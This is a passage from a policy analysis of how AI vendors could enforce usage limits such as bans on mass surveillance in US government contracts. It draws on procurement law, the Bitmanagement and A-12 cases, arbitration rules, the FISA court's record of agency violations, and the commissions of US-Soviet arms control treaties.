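The duty to proceed has a gap that could matter for usage limits. The basic version of the clause covers claims "arising under" the contract, which the regulation defines as claims that another clause of the contract could resolve by providing the relief the contractor wants. If no clause does that, the claim only "relates to" the contract, and the contractor must keep working only if the agency chose the stricter version, Alternate I. A contract that forbids mass surveillance but doesn't set out what happens after a violation might therefore leave the vendor freer to stop than one with a detailed suspension clause. That would be a strange result, and few vendors would want to risk a large contract on it. A safer course is to include a term that lets the vendor suspend service during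 a dispute, whatever the contracting officer decides. An agency that accepted this term would lose much of the benefit of the duty to proceed.

The duty to keep performing makes sense in a price dispute, because a squadron can't wait for spare parts while lawyers argue, and the contractor can recover the money later with interest. A dispute over a use limit is different because the harm may be complete before anyone rules, and interest paid to the contractor doesn't compensate the four thousand people whose home addresses are on the agency's list.

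### Agreements outside the Act

The Contract Disputes Act applies to contracts for the "procurement" of goods and services. Lawyers generally consider other transaction agreements for prototypes to be outside the Act, as does the Pentagon in its guide to these agreements. The Pentagon's four AI agreements of 2025 are of this type.

Disputes under such an agreement follow whatever procedure the parties wrote into it. The procedures agreed in 2025 are hard to establish because the copies The Intercept obtained are heavily redacted. A model agreement long used by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, suggests the usual pattern. The parties first try to settle the dispute by discussion. If that fails, the party with the complaint puts it in writing, and DARPA's director or someone the director appoints conducts a final review. The result is final "to the extent permitted by law". The director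 outranks a contracting officer but is no more independent of the customer.

A vendor could probably still sue for breach. *Constitutional Limitations on Federal Government Participation in Binding Arbitration* (1995), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, lists the Tucker Act among the main statutes in which Congress has allowed suits against the government. The Act covers contract claims in the Court of Federal Claims. But judges have disagreed, mostly in cases brought by losing bidders, about how far that court's jurisdiction over other transactions extends, so a vendor might spend its first year in court arguing over jurisdiction.

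The 2026 deals are harder to categorize. The passages OpenAI has published from its classified agreement include no disputes clause. Purchases by civilian agencies are often easier to categorize. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) reports that GSA announced in April that it was restoring Anthropic's models to its main catalogue. An order from that catalogue is an ordinary procurement, and the Act applies to it.

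Being outside the Act also has an advantage for a vendor, because the parties to an other transaction have more freedom to design their own dispute procedure, including one with an outside decider. Nothing public suggests that any of the AI developers asked for this in 2025.

### A vendor with no contract to enforce

Only a party to a federal contract can bring a claim under the Act. Lawyers call this contractual relationship privity, and Cohen Seglias' *Government Contracting Database* lists it among the conditions for submitting a claim. A developer whose model reaches the agency inside a contractor's product usually doesn't have privity with the government.

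For example, Anthropic supplies the department through Palantir. If Anthropic thought the department had violated the limits, it could ask Palantir to bring a claim in Palantir's own name on Anthropic's behalf. To help a supplier, Palantir would have to accuse one of its most important customers of unlawful or embarrassing conduct. Even if Palantir agreed, the board would be interpreting Palantir's contract with the department, which might not contain the limit. Palantir would also have to keep its platform running while the claim was pending, which would give it a strong reason to press Anthropic not to withdraw.

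### The Navy's 429,604 copies

One software company got around its lack of a contract with the government by suing for copyright infringement. Its case is also the best guide to what a vendor might win when an agency exceeds a licence.

Bitmanagement, a small German firm, made BS Contact Geo, a program for displaying 3D graphics. Taft's *Remanded for Damages* (2021) recounts that the US Navy bought it through a reseller, with each licence covering one computer. Staff moved around, and the Navy had trouble tracking and transferring the licences, so it discussed a new arrangement directly with Bitmanagement. Under that arrangement, according to Stanford's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US*, the Navy could install the program widely, but only 20 people could use it at once, and a tracking application called Flexera would enforce that limit.

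In 2013 the Navy copied the program onto every computer in its main network. It had paid for 119 copies and made 429,604, according to Crowell & Moring's *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021). Flexera did not limit the number of users. Bitmanagement sued in the Court of Federal Claims in 2016 under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), which lets copyright owners claim compensation from the government whether or not they have a contract with it.

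Bitmanagement lost at first. The two sides had never signed a licence for the mass installation, but the trial court found that their conduct had created an implied one that permitted the copying. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that there was an implied licence and still reversed the decision. Judge O'Malley's 2021 opinion held that the trial judge should also have asked whether the Navy had kept to the licence. Using Flexera was a condition of the permission to copy, because without it Bitmanagement would have been giving away unlimited use for the price of a few licences. The Navy had not met the condition, so its copies were unlicensed and infringed the copyright. (Judge Newman agreed with the result but would have found no implied licence.)

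The outcome of the Navy case depended mostly on the distinction between a condition and an ordinary promise. A customer that breaks a promise in a licence has breached a contract, and only the other party to that contract can bring a claim. If it fails to meet a condition, it has no permission, and the copyright owner can sue. An AI developer that supplies the government through a prime contractor might therefore try to write its usage limit as a condition of the licence, but it is doubtful whether that would work. The Navy had plainly made copies, whereas an agency that runs a forbidden search on a model it has already installed may not copy anything that copyright protects. Courts have also not settled how far copyright covers a model's weights.

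Bitmanagement proved the violation fairly easily because the condition concerned monitoring. The court had to decide only whether the Navy had used the tracker as agreed, not what any sailor was doing with the program. An AI developer could similarly make a working log, open to an inspector, a condition of its licence. The agency could still dispute the meaning of "surveillance", but a missing log would itself be a violation and would be much easier to prove.

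Bitmanagement recovered far less than it sought. On remand it asked for $155.4 million, according to Mondaq's *Lower court instructed to look at actual usage in determining damages award*, roughly the price of a licence for every copy. The Federal Circuit had already ruled out that measure. The trial judge had to estimate what the two sides would have agreed for the Navy's actual use beyond what the licence allowed. In 2022 the judge awarded $154,400 plus compensation for delay, as the Court of Federal Claims' *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. USA* (2022) records. The award was about a thousandth of the demand, or 36 cents a copy. Bitmanagement had lowered its demand to $85 million by its second appeal, but the Federal Circuit upheld the smaller award in January 2025, more than eight years after the case began. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Affirms COFC Decision Limiting Infringement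 Damages to Copies of Software* (2025) summarises the court's approach as damages per use and not per copy.

That method makes sense for a graphics program that most of the Navy's computers never ran, but it would produce odd results for a red line. A judge would have to imagine what the vendor would have charged for a use it had refused to sell at any price, or fall back on the ordinary price of the service. At that price, the search after the protest might cost a few dollars of computing time. An agency that expected to pay so little could treat the damages as a modest fee for crossing the line.

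The vendor also couldn't easily get an order making the government stop. IP Update quotes the Federal Circuit as saying that a copyright owner suing the government is entitled only to "reasonable and entire compensation". The Court of Federal Claims doesn't normally issue injunctions in disputes over contract performance, and the boards can grant only the relief that the court could. A district court can order an agency to stop breaking the law, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic, but it usually won't hear a claim that depends on a contract. The nearest substitute is a declaration of what the contract means. Most agencies would probably obey one, if only because their lawyers would advise it.

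### The A-12 and the problem of secrets

The leading case on secret evidence also involved the Navy. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers, at a fixed price of about $4.8 billion. The work ran late and over budget. In January 1991 the contracting officer terminated the contract for default, and the government demanded back about $1.35 billion it had already paid.

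The companies sued in the Court of Federal Claims. They argued that the government knew things about stealth from earlier secret aircraft that it should have shared, and that its silence excused the delays. Contract law recognises this defence, called superior knowledge. To assess it, the court needed to know what the government had learned, but the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The companies' lawyers had seen some classified material. However, secrets leaked during the litigation, and the trial judge decided that nobody could safely try this part of the case. The lower courts eventually upheld the termination without ruling on the defence.

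In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a unanimous Supreme Court found this unfair. Justice Scalia wrote that the government could not collect on its claim while its own secrecy prevented the companies from proving a plausible defence. The companies could not win the $1.2 billion they wanted on an untested defence either, so the Court left both sides where they had been on the day the companies sued. Scalia reasoned that firms and agencies contracting for secret technology know that a court may be unable to enforce their contracts, and can account for that risk beforehand. He limited the ruling to disputes in which both sides had enough evidence for a trial but the secrets prevented a reliable judgment. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the termination, when the companies agreed to provide aircraft and other credits worth about $400 million.

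When a court declines to decide a dispute over a usage limit because the evidence is secret, the outcome depends largely on which side is already better off. If the vendor sues over a secret search and the privilege removes the log from the case, the agency keeps the list of addresses and pays nothing. If instead the vendor runs the model on its own servers, sees the search and cuts the agency off, the government may sue for breach, and the vendor may reply that the agency broke the contract first. If the vendor can't prove that without secret evidence, the reasoning in *General Dynamics* suggests that the government can't recover damages either. The decision is therefore most useful to vendors that can already stop the service themselves. It would have helped Anthropic very little, since Anthropic could not shut off a model on the department's systems. Even if a court refused to help the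 government collect damages, the department could still take its next contract elsewhere.

Classified evidence doesn't always lead to this outcome, because cleared lawyers and judges can handle much of it when the agency cooperates. But the agency chooses whether to cooperate, and it will be less willing the more embarrassing the search is.

### The protest search, step by step

The arrangement most favourable to the vendor is an ordinary procurement contract, made directly with the agency, whose text bans "mass domestic surveillance". In this example, a unit runs the search of phone records on a classified network.

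| Step | What the rules provide | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor learns of the search | Six years to bring a claim, from when the vendor knew or should have known of the breach | The vendor can't read the prompts and may never hear of it |
| It writes a claim | A money claim over $100,000 needs a signed certificate that the data are accurate as far as the vendor knows | An employee who knows the facts may not be free to put them in an unclassified letter |
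| The contracting officer decides | 60 days, or a "reasonable time" | The officer may lack access to the operation, or defer to the lawyers who approved it |
| A board or court takes the case | 90 days to appeal, or 12 months to sue | The government may invoke state secrets |
| It rules | No fixed deadline for large or non-monetary claims | An appeal can add years |
| The remedy | Money, or a declaration of what the limit means | The unit already has the addresses |

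The process would most likely end at the first step, because the vendor would never hear of the search. If it did, 60 days for the officer and 90 for the appeal would take five months before a board opened the file, and the unit could run a similar search every evening until then. The boards have faster procedures, which aim for a decision within 120 or 180 days of the vendor's request, but Congress limited them to disputes of at most $100,000, or $150,000 if the vendor is a small business.

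The route is more promising for disputes over what the contract's words mean. A vendor that didn't know of any specific search could still ask the contracting officer whether the limit covers analysis of bulk location data the agency bought, and appeal if it disliked the answer. That claim needs no secret evidence or certificate, and a ruling would apply to every later search under the contract. The agency's best reply would be that there is no live dispute, since it has never admitted running such searches. A vendor could improve its chances by getting the agency to put its interpretation of the limit in writing, ideally before signing.

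A company would need some courage to file a claim. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the department turned a dispute over commercial terms into a finding about supply chain risk. Whether or not that describes Anthropic's case fairly, a company considering a claim will have noticed what happened to Anthropic after a disagreement that never reached a contracting officer.

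### Could a cleared arbitrator decide sooner?

One improvement would be a clause that names an arbitrator with a security clearance, gives that person the log, and calls for a ruling within days. Federal law seems to permit a clause like this, though the agency would have to agree to it.

The Justice Department long thought the Constitution prevented the government from agreeing to binding arbitration, because the Appointments Clause sets out how the government must appoint its officers and arbitrators do not go through that process. The department's Office of Legal Counsel abandoned this view in 1994. It explained the following year that an arbitrator hired for one dispute holds no continuing government position and so isn't an officer. The office found no general constitutional bar to binding arbitration, but warned that the Constitution could still limit it substantially in particular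 cases.

The U.S. Code's *Authorization of arbitration* lets an agency and a vendor agree to arbitrate before or after a dispute arises, so the original contract can include an arbitration clause. The agreement must be in writing and state the largest award the arbitrator can make. An agency can't require a vendor to accept arbitration as a condition of the contract, but a vendor can ask for it. The final award binds the government, and a court can enforce it. Until 1996, the head of the agency could cancel an award before it became final.

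The practical obstacle is that the head of the agency must first issue guidance on binding arbitration, after consulting the Attorney General. A government guide to dispute resolution, *Ch.21*, calls binding arbitration "extremely rare" and names only the Federal Aviation Administration and the Navy as having guidance on it for contracts. Air Force policy generally rules out binding arbitration. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the 2025 agreements, isn't part of the Navy, so it would probably need its own guidance.

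The Navy's *Use of Binding Arbitration for Contract Controversies* (2007) shows what a procedure for usage limits could look like, and it covers disputes that aren't about money. It suggests closing the evidence within 180 days of the agreement to arbitrate, and the arbitrator then has 30 days to rule. The parties would have to agree on a much shorter schedule for a search that takes one evening. Judges of the Armed Services Board can serve as arbitrators, which would help with clearances. Outsiders can serve too, and the government's guide mentions engineers and scientists for technical disputes. If a party refuses an order to produce evidence under its control, the arbitrator may draw a conclusion against it, which is especially useful for a vendor that has no logs. An agency that withheld the record of the protest search could lose because of that refusal, leaving the vendor better off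 than under *General Dynamics*.

The same rules discourage arbitration in this sort of case. Under the U.S. Code's *General authority*, agencies should consider avoiding arbitration when a dispute raises significant questions of government policy, seriously affects people who aren't parties, or needs a full public record. The protest search arguably meets all three conditions. The Navy goes further and won't arbitrate such disputes unless a senior lawyer is satisfied that arbitration would be in the government's best interests. That lawyer must also approve each arbitration individually, so a clause signed in advance might not be enough under the Navy's rules. A subcontractor such as Anthropic would again need the prime contractor to sponsor its claim.

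There are good reasons for these warnings. The agency and the vendor would choose the arbitrator together, and the four thousand people on the list would have no say in the hearing and might never learn that it took place. An award also sets no precedent for unrelated disputes, so another agency could run the same search the next week and start the argument again.

The arbitrator's independence would also be a problem, because the executive branch could withdraw the arbitrator's clearance, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. A clause could name two or three substitutes in case that happened, and let the vendor suspend the disputed use if none of them is available. It could also avoid most of the trouble over injunctions by having the arbitrator decide only whether the use was inside the limit. The contract would set the consequence, for example that the vendor may block that kind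 of request until the parties agree otherwise. This still requires a vendor that can block the requests, or an agency willing to block them on its own network.

Such a clause looks lawful if the agency has the necessary guidance and the right officials approve. For contracts under the Contract Disputes Act, the parties can instead agree to a summary trial after the contracting officer's decision. This requires neither new guidance nor a private arbitrator. A single board judge hears the case informally and may rule as soon as the hearing ends, with little or no right of appeal. The Air Force avoids arbitration but accepts summary trials. Agencies have had little reason to offer AI vendors either procedure, because without one the agency's own reading applies for months or years without disadvantaging the agency.

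## The US surveillance court: a cleared outsider rules on secret uses

The United States already has something like a cleared arbitrator for secret surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the limits on certain kinds of spying, rules on violations, and can order an agency to stop. Its judges see classified evidence, so they can decide the kind of case that secrecy made impossible to try in the A-12 litigation. But they rely mainly on the government to tell them what the agencies did, and it has sometimes done so years late.

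### Approving the rules each year

The Chief Justice chooses eleven federal district judges for the court, each for a single term of up to seven years. They keep their life-tenured posts, so a president who dislikes a ruling can't dismiss the judge who wrote it. Congress created the court in 1978 to rule on individual wiretaps. The government has to show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

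Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, works more like the usage limits in an AI contract. It lets agencies collect foreigners' calls and emails from American companies without an order for each target, under rules the court approves. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit procedures for choosing targets, handling what the agencies collect, and searching it later. The search rules matter most to Americans, because anyone who writes to a foreign target may end up in the database, where an FBI agent can look them up by name.

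A judge checks the procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment. If the procedures fall short, the government has 30 days to correct them or stop using them. It can appeal to a three-judge Court of Review. A company that thinks an order to hand over data is unlawful can challenge it before the same judges, who can hold the company in contempt if it refuses to comply without bringing a challenge. AI vendors have no such forum for disputes over their usage limits.

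The judge also asks whether the agencies are likely to follow the new procedures, and the best evidence is whether they followed the old ones. The yearly approval is therefore also a ruling on recent violations, and discussion of them takes up nearly a third of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

The court has no inspectors. An agency that discovers a problem reports it to the Justice Department's National Security Division and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). For example, if the NSA learns that a target is inside the United States, it must stop collecting and report this within five business days. The division's lawyers also audit the FBI's searches, and they send the court notices of individual incidents and a quarterly report. People usually call this self-reporting, although the staff who run the searches and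 the lawyers who write the reports are separate groups that answer to the same president.

### The telephone alert list

On 24 May 2006, the court first allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. The records showed who called whom and when. Analysts could search them for a number only if there was a reasonable suspicion, based on stated facts, that it was linked to terrorism.

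The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and compared it with the incoming records every day. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers asked about the list after a briefing at the NSA and then told the court, more than two and a half years after the programme began. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) recorded that only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list had passed the suspicion test.

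In his first order, Judge Reggie Walton asked who in the executive branch had known and raised the possibility of contempt or a referral to investigators (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). In its reply, the government admitted that it had described the list to the court inaccurately and had no authority to use it that way, but asked him to leave the collection order in place (U.S. government, 2009).

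The suspicion test applied to searches of the data archive. The NSA explained that some at the agency had apparently concluded that newly arriving records were not yet in the archive, so the test did not cover them. Walton rejected this reading because it made the test optional. He had the authority to interpret the test, so his reading prevailed as soon as he learned of the dispute, but until then the agency had applied its own.

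On 2 March, in an order that Lawfare describes as caustic at times, Walton stopped the NSA from deciding for itself which numbers to search and required it to get the court's approval for each one, except where someone's life was in immediate danger. He wrote that the agency had "frequently and systemically violated" the procedures, a finding the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court repeated in its next order. The collection itself continued. A system-wide review that he ordered found more violations, and in September the court let the NSA approve numbers itself again.

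### Domestic emails in the internet collection

The government disclosed the next large violation in a letter of 2 May 2011, which the legal study site Quimbee summarises. The NSA was tapping the internet's main cables under Section 702. It captured some messages in bundles, such as the list of messages on someone's email screen, which could include messages between Americans that had nothing to do with a target.

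The NSA reviewed about 50,000 captured items by hand to estimate how many contained purely domestic messages. According to a later summary by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, Judge John Bates concluded that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of such items a year. Common Dreams (2013) puts the number of messages at up to 56,000 a year. Lawfare reports that the NSA was acquiring about 250 million internet communications annually, so 56,000 would be roughly one in 4,500. The practice had run since 2008, and judges had approved the programme in the meantime without knowing what it captured.

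On 3 October 2011, Bates ruled for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the collection of these bundles was partly "deficient on statutory and constitutional grounds". The NSA told staff in an internal newsletter (2013) that some of the collection had to stop after 30 days unless the agency fixed every deficiency. The government wrote stricter rules for handling the bundles, and Bates approved them on 30 November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The public learned of the ruling in August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks.

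Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major programme. Even with a security clearance, he had not known how the taps worked. A judge overseeing a military AI system would probably have the same difficulty, and might need someone to check a sample of its outputs by hand.

### When is a filter a search?

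The later rulings mostly concern the FBI. In 2018 the court found the bureau's procedures deficient, partly because agents had run large batches of searches without suspicion (Blakeway-Phillips, 2025). The government appealed and lost on the main point, and the FBI had to start recording why agents wanted to read an American's messages.

The improper searches continued. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, counts more than 278,000 between 2020 and early 2022. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, reports in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that the FBI looked up protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department audits uncovered many of these searches. The court kept approving the programme while the FBI added training and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.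 In 2024 Congress wrote many of these changes into law.

By the spring of 2025, auditors had found that 171 of 19,364 searches, or 0.9%, did not meet the legal standard, down from 4.2% a year earlier. One field office still had an error rate of 11.6%.

However, the same opinion describes a tool that makes those figures hard to trust. It showed FBI staff a list of the people who had communicated with a target and let them pick one and read that person's messages. The FBI had treated this as sorting the results of an earlier search. The Justice Department concluded that each pick was a new search that required a record and, for an American, prior approval. The department lacked the historical data to tell whether those searches had been proper. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. The low error rate therefore covers only what the FBI had counted as a search. As the Brennan Center points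 out, nobody may ever know the true number for 2024.

AI could raise this question constantly. If an analyst asks a model to summarise everything a foreign target received, and then what one American correspondent wrote, the second request might count as a search or just as a follow-up. Whether the limit applies depends on the answer, as with the meaning of "surveillance" in OpenAI's contract.

### The secret ruling of March 2026

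On 17 March 2026, the court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the reasoning. The court held that an analyst who narrows results to one American's messages is searching for that American, and that agencies must redesign the tools accordingly. The government had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem.

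The Brennan Center says the FBI's newer tool was operating "seemingly with DOJ’s blessing". If so, this failure is more worrying than the earlier ones. Justice Department lawyers, who normally alert the court, had reported the previous tool as a violation, but this time they had apparently accepted the agencies' reading, and only the judge disagreed.

It is unclear how serious the violations were. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the opinion, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" (Wyden, 2026). The administration says only, in its talking points, that its approach "could present deficiencies". The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the opinion to be released by 15 May, and federal law requires release within 180 days in any case, according to Wyden's office. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*,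 reports that the statutory deadline passed on 13 September. The opinion was still secret in late October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June. Collection can continue until March 2027 under existing orders, which the court still oversees. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target. Intelligence chiefs asked Congress in November to restore the law, but as of 18 November lawmakers had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes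 and Mark Warner, were pushing for a vote before newly elected members arrived.

The FBI's recorded searches for Americans rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The total is far below the level of a few years ago, but if the Brennan Center is right about the newer tools, this count is incomplete too. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics cannot agree on how to interpret the numbers, despite 56 changes to the law in 2024.

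### One-sided hearings and self-reporting

Critics have long objected that the court usually hears only the government. A judge who hears one side may miss a weakness in its argument, or not realise that a technical description is wrong, as happened in 2009 and 2011. Defenders usually reply that since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances, called amici curiae, to argue points the government won't. In 2024 Congress strengthened their role in the yearly Section 702 reviews.

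A 2025 case supports this reply. The government wanted to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, and the court appointed two advisers. In February the court found the proposed rules for searching and handling the data inadequate. Targets would not need a link to a foreign power, so the agencies were likely to collect many more Americans' messages about ordinary matters. The government revised the rules, and the court approved the programme in April, according to ODNI (2025). The court therefore dealt with the problem before the programme began. But Bates found serious faults in 2011 without outside advisers, so the advisers may not deserve all the credit. They also work largely from the government's account of the facts.

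The phone-records, internet and FBI cases all reached the court through the executive branch. Defenders of self-reporting can cite this in its favor, but the argument is somewhat circular because the court has few other ways to learn of a violation. Unreported violations don't appear in the record, so the record can't show how common they are.

The record shows that judges can get more information from the government by asking again. After an error in a software update, the FBI kept about 72 million items past their deletion date. The court ordered a further report, and the government disclosed that staff had opened 130,514 of the items after they should have been deleted. In another dispute, the government filed a "final" notice that certain NSA searches were lawful. The court did not think the evidence fully supported this and demanded more.

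Reporting can also deteriorate for mundane reasons. When the NSA moved to new compliance software in 2024, late notices of certain incidents rose from 63 in one quarter to 889 in the next. At least some violations are deliberate. When ODNI released a September 2024 opinion, it withheld passages to protect a law enforcement investigation of intentional FISA violations.

Self-reporting seems to have worked best where the agency kept a log, lawyers from another office read it, and a judge could penalise the agency for failing to report violations. It failed with the FBI's filter because there was no adequate log. If the Department of War ran a model without usable logs, even honest auditors would always face the same problem.

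### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Most large agencies have an inspector general, who can examine records of secret activity but can't order anyone to change it. Inspectors general report to both the agency's head and Congress, and they sometimes find what the court misses. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported in 2019 that the applications had at least 17 significant errors or omissions. He then sampled other applications and found apparent errors in all 25 whose supporting files he reviewed. The judges had relied on the FBI's summaries, which Horowitz's staff checked against the files.

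The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes more broadly. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. In 2014 the board concluded that the NSA's phone-records programme lacked a sound legal basis, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended requiring the FBI to get the surveillance court's approval before searching for Americans' messages. The House rejected a warrant requirement for such searches in 2024 on a tied vote.

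The board needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the White House removed the board's three Democrats, leaving one Republican. Without a quorum, the board could not open new investigations or issue reports in its own name, although the remaining member and staff could continue some existing work. Two of the dismissed members sued, and the case went to Walton, the judge who had ruled on the phone records in 2009. In May he ruled that the removals were unlawful, partly because members could hardly oversee a president's agencies if that president could dismiss them at will. The D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling within weeks.

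Also in January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Pentagon, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons that the law requires. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general, reasoning that the President could give the notice and dismiss them again.

In both cases the government disabled or weakened a reviewer without changing its legal powers. It can also do this by not filling seats, which left the privacy board without a quorum from early 2017 until late 2018. The surveillance court is much better protected because the Chief Justice fills its seats. An outside reviewer for military AI would need similar protection, or at least members whom the customer can't remove and who stay until their successors arrive.

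### Proposals for AI

Nobody described so far would necessarily have reviewed the search of phone records after the protest. The surveillance court oversees data that agencies collect under FISA, but this agency bought the records from a broker. An inspector general could investigate, but only after learning of the search.

Several bills would tighten the limits on surveillance. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, lists three from 2026: the Government Surveillance Reform Act, the SAFE Act, and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act. The Congressional Research Service says another bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant to search Section 702 data using Americans' names or other identifiers. A judge would then decide whether to allow the search beforehand, and an auditor could prove a violation by showing that the agent had no warrant, much as Bitmanagement could show that the Navy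 had not used the agreed tracker. Intelligence agencies object that warrants would slow urgent investigations.

These rules would apply whether an analyst or an AI model ran the search. But a warrant rule limited to Section 702 data would not cover location records that agencies buy. In 2024 the House passed a separate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but it did not become law.

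The draft defence bill on human judgment over weapons creates no comparable judge. An inspector general or a congressional committee might later conclude that a commander had broken the standard, but could not order the unit to stop.

Researchers have suggested ways for outsiders to monitor governments without their cooperation. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. By 2026, four of the ten showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The average share of text flagged was about 5% in the American sources and 7% in the Chinese ones. They note that US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses but that defence and intelligence are exempt, so an outside measure could reveal adoption the inventories omit. A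 journalist might use it to discover that writers for an army journal use a chatbot, but it would not show whether anyone had broken a limit, since the unit that searched the phone records would publish nothing to test.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving committees a binding veto over the transfer or deployment of AI research. Universities, funders and publishers could create the committees without a new treaty. For surveillance systems, members would include civil rights advocates and people from the communities under surveillance, with the same voting power as technical experts. A committee could act on a credible risk of military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups, or violations of international law. The proposal includes an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation.

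The paper supports this with a simple model of how responsibility weakens along a chain of n organisations. If α is the chance that each link coordinates with the next, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

ρ(n) = α^(n−1) / n

With the paper's default values, α = 0.95 and n = 6, this comes to about 13%. With a veto, the share is 100% by assumption. The comparison illustrates the argument but can't show that a real committee would have that effect, since members might lack information or give in to pressure.

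The veto also comes at a different stage from a violation finding. A committee that could act on any credible military integration could block almost every contract with the Department of War, so it would mostly be deciding whether to supply the department at all. If it approved a sale on condition of no mass surveillance, and the model then ran on a classified network, it would have to rely on the department to report violations and, unlike Walton, would have no power to demand an explanation.

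## The ABM and INF treaties: joint commissions of the two parties

Judge Walton could order the NSA to stop because American law gave a court authority over it, but no court had authority over the United States and the Soviet Union when they began limiting their nuclear weapons in 1972. Each watched the other with satellites and other remote sensors and decided for itself whether the other was complying. They also created joint commissions, in which their own representatives discussed compliance and could act only by agreement. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the two countries did not create an independent organisation to gather data, settle disputes or enforce the limits. Iran's nuclear programme later came under an inspectorate of that kind.

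OpenAI and the Department of War planned a working group that would also bring vendor and customer together, but the arms control commissions had a formal role in compliance and exercised it for decades.

### A commission without a vote

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted weapons for shooting down long-range missiles. The idea was that if neither country could protect itself from retaliation, neither would dare to attack first. Article XIII (in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*) created a Standing Consultative Commission to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". American negotiators proposed such a forum in the second week of the talks because they expected an agreement this complex to cause arguments, according to a 1976 White House paper in the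 Ford Presidential Library.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) gives an unusually frank account of how the commission worked. It is the declassified transcript of a secret hearing with Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, who had held the post before him. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it liked. The delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The commissioners took turns presiding.

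The commission had no outside chair and took no votes. Either country could raise any complaint, but the accused country only had to consider it and supplied information voluntarily. The commission could make binding rules if both countries signed them, as they did in 1974 with procedures for dismantling old missile launchers. It could not find a violation if the accused country objected. A country that remained dissatisfied could withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

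The commission also met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Buchheim thought this privacy contributed a good deal to its success. In his experience, Soviet officials would tolerate almost any accusation in private but resented Americans "going around the world calling them liars and cheats". The Soviets complained formally when the American press ran stories about alleged violations before a session in 1975. In his memorandum, Emil Michael complained similarly about Anthropic's dealings with the press.

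Privacy prevents outsiders from checking the result. The US government partly made up for this by briefing several committees of Congress. Graybeal added that, whatever the regulations said, the negotiating record made clear that neither commissioner could veto what either government chose to publish.

### Settling a complaint without a verdict

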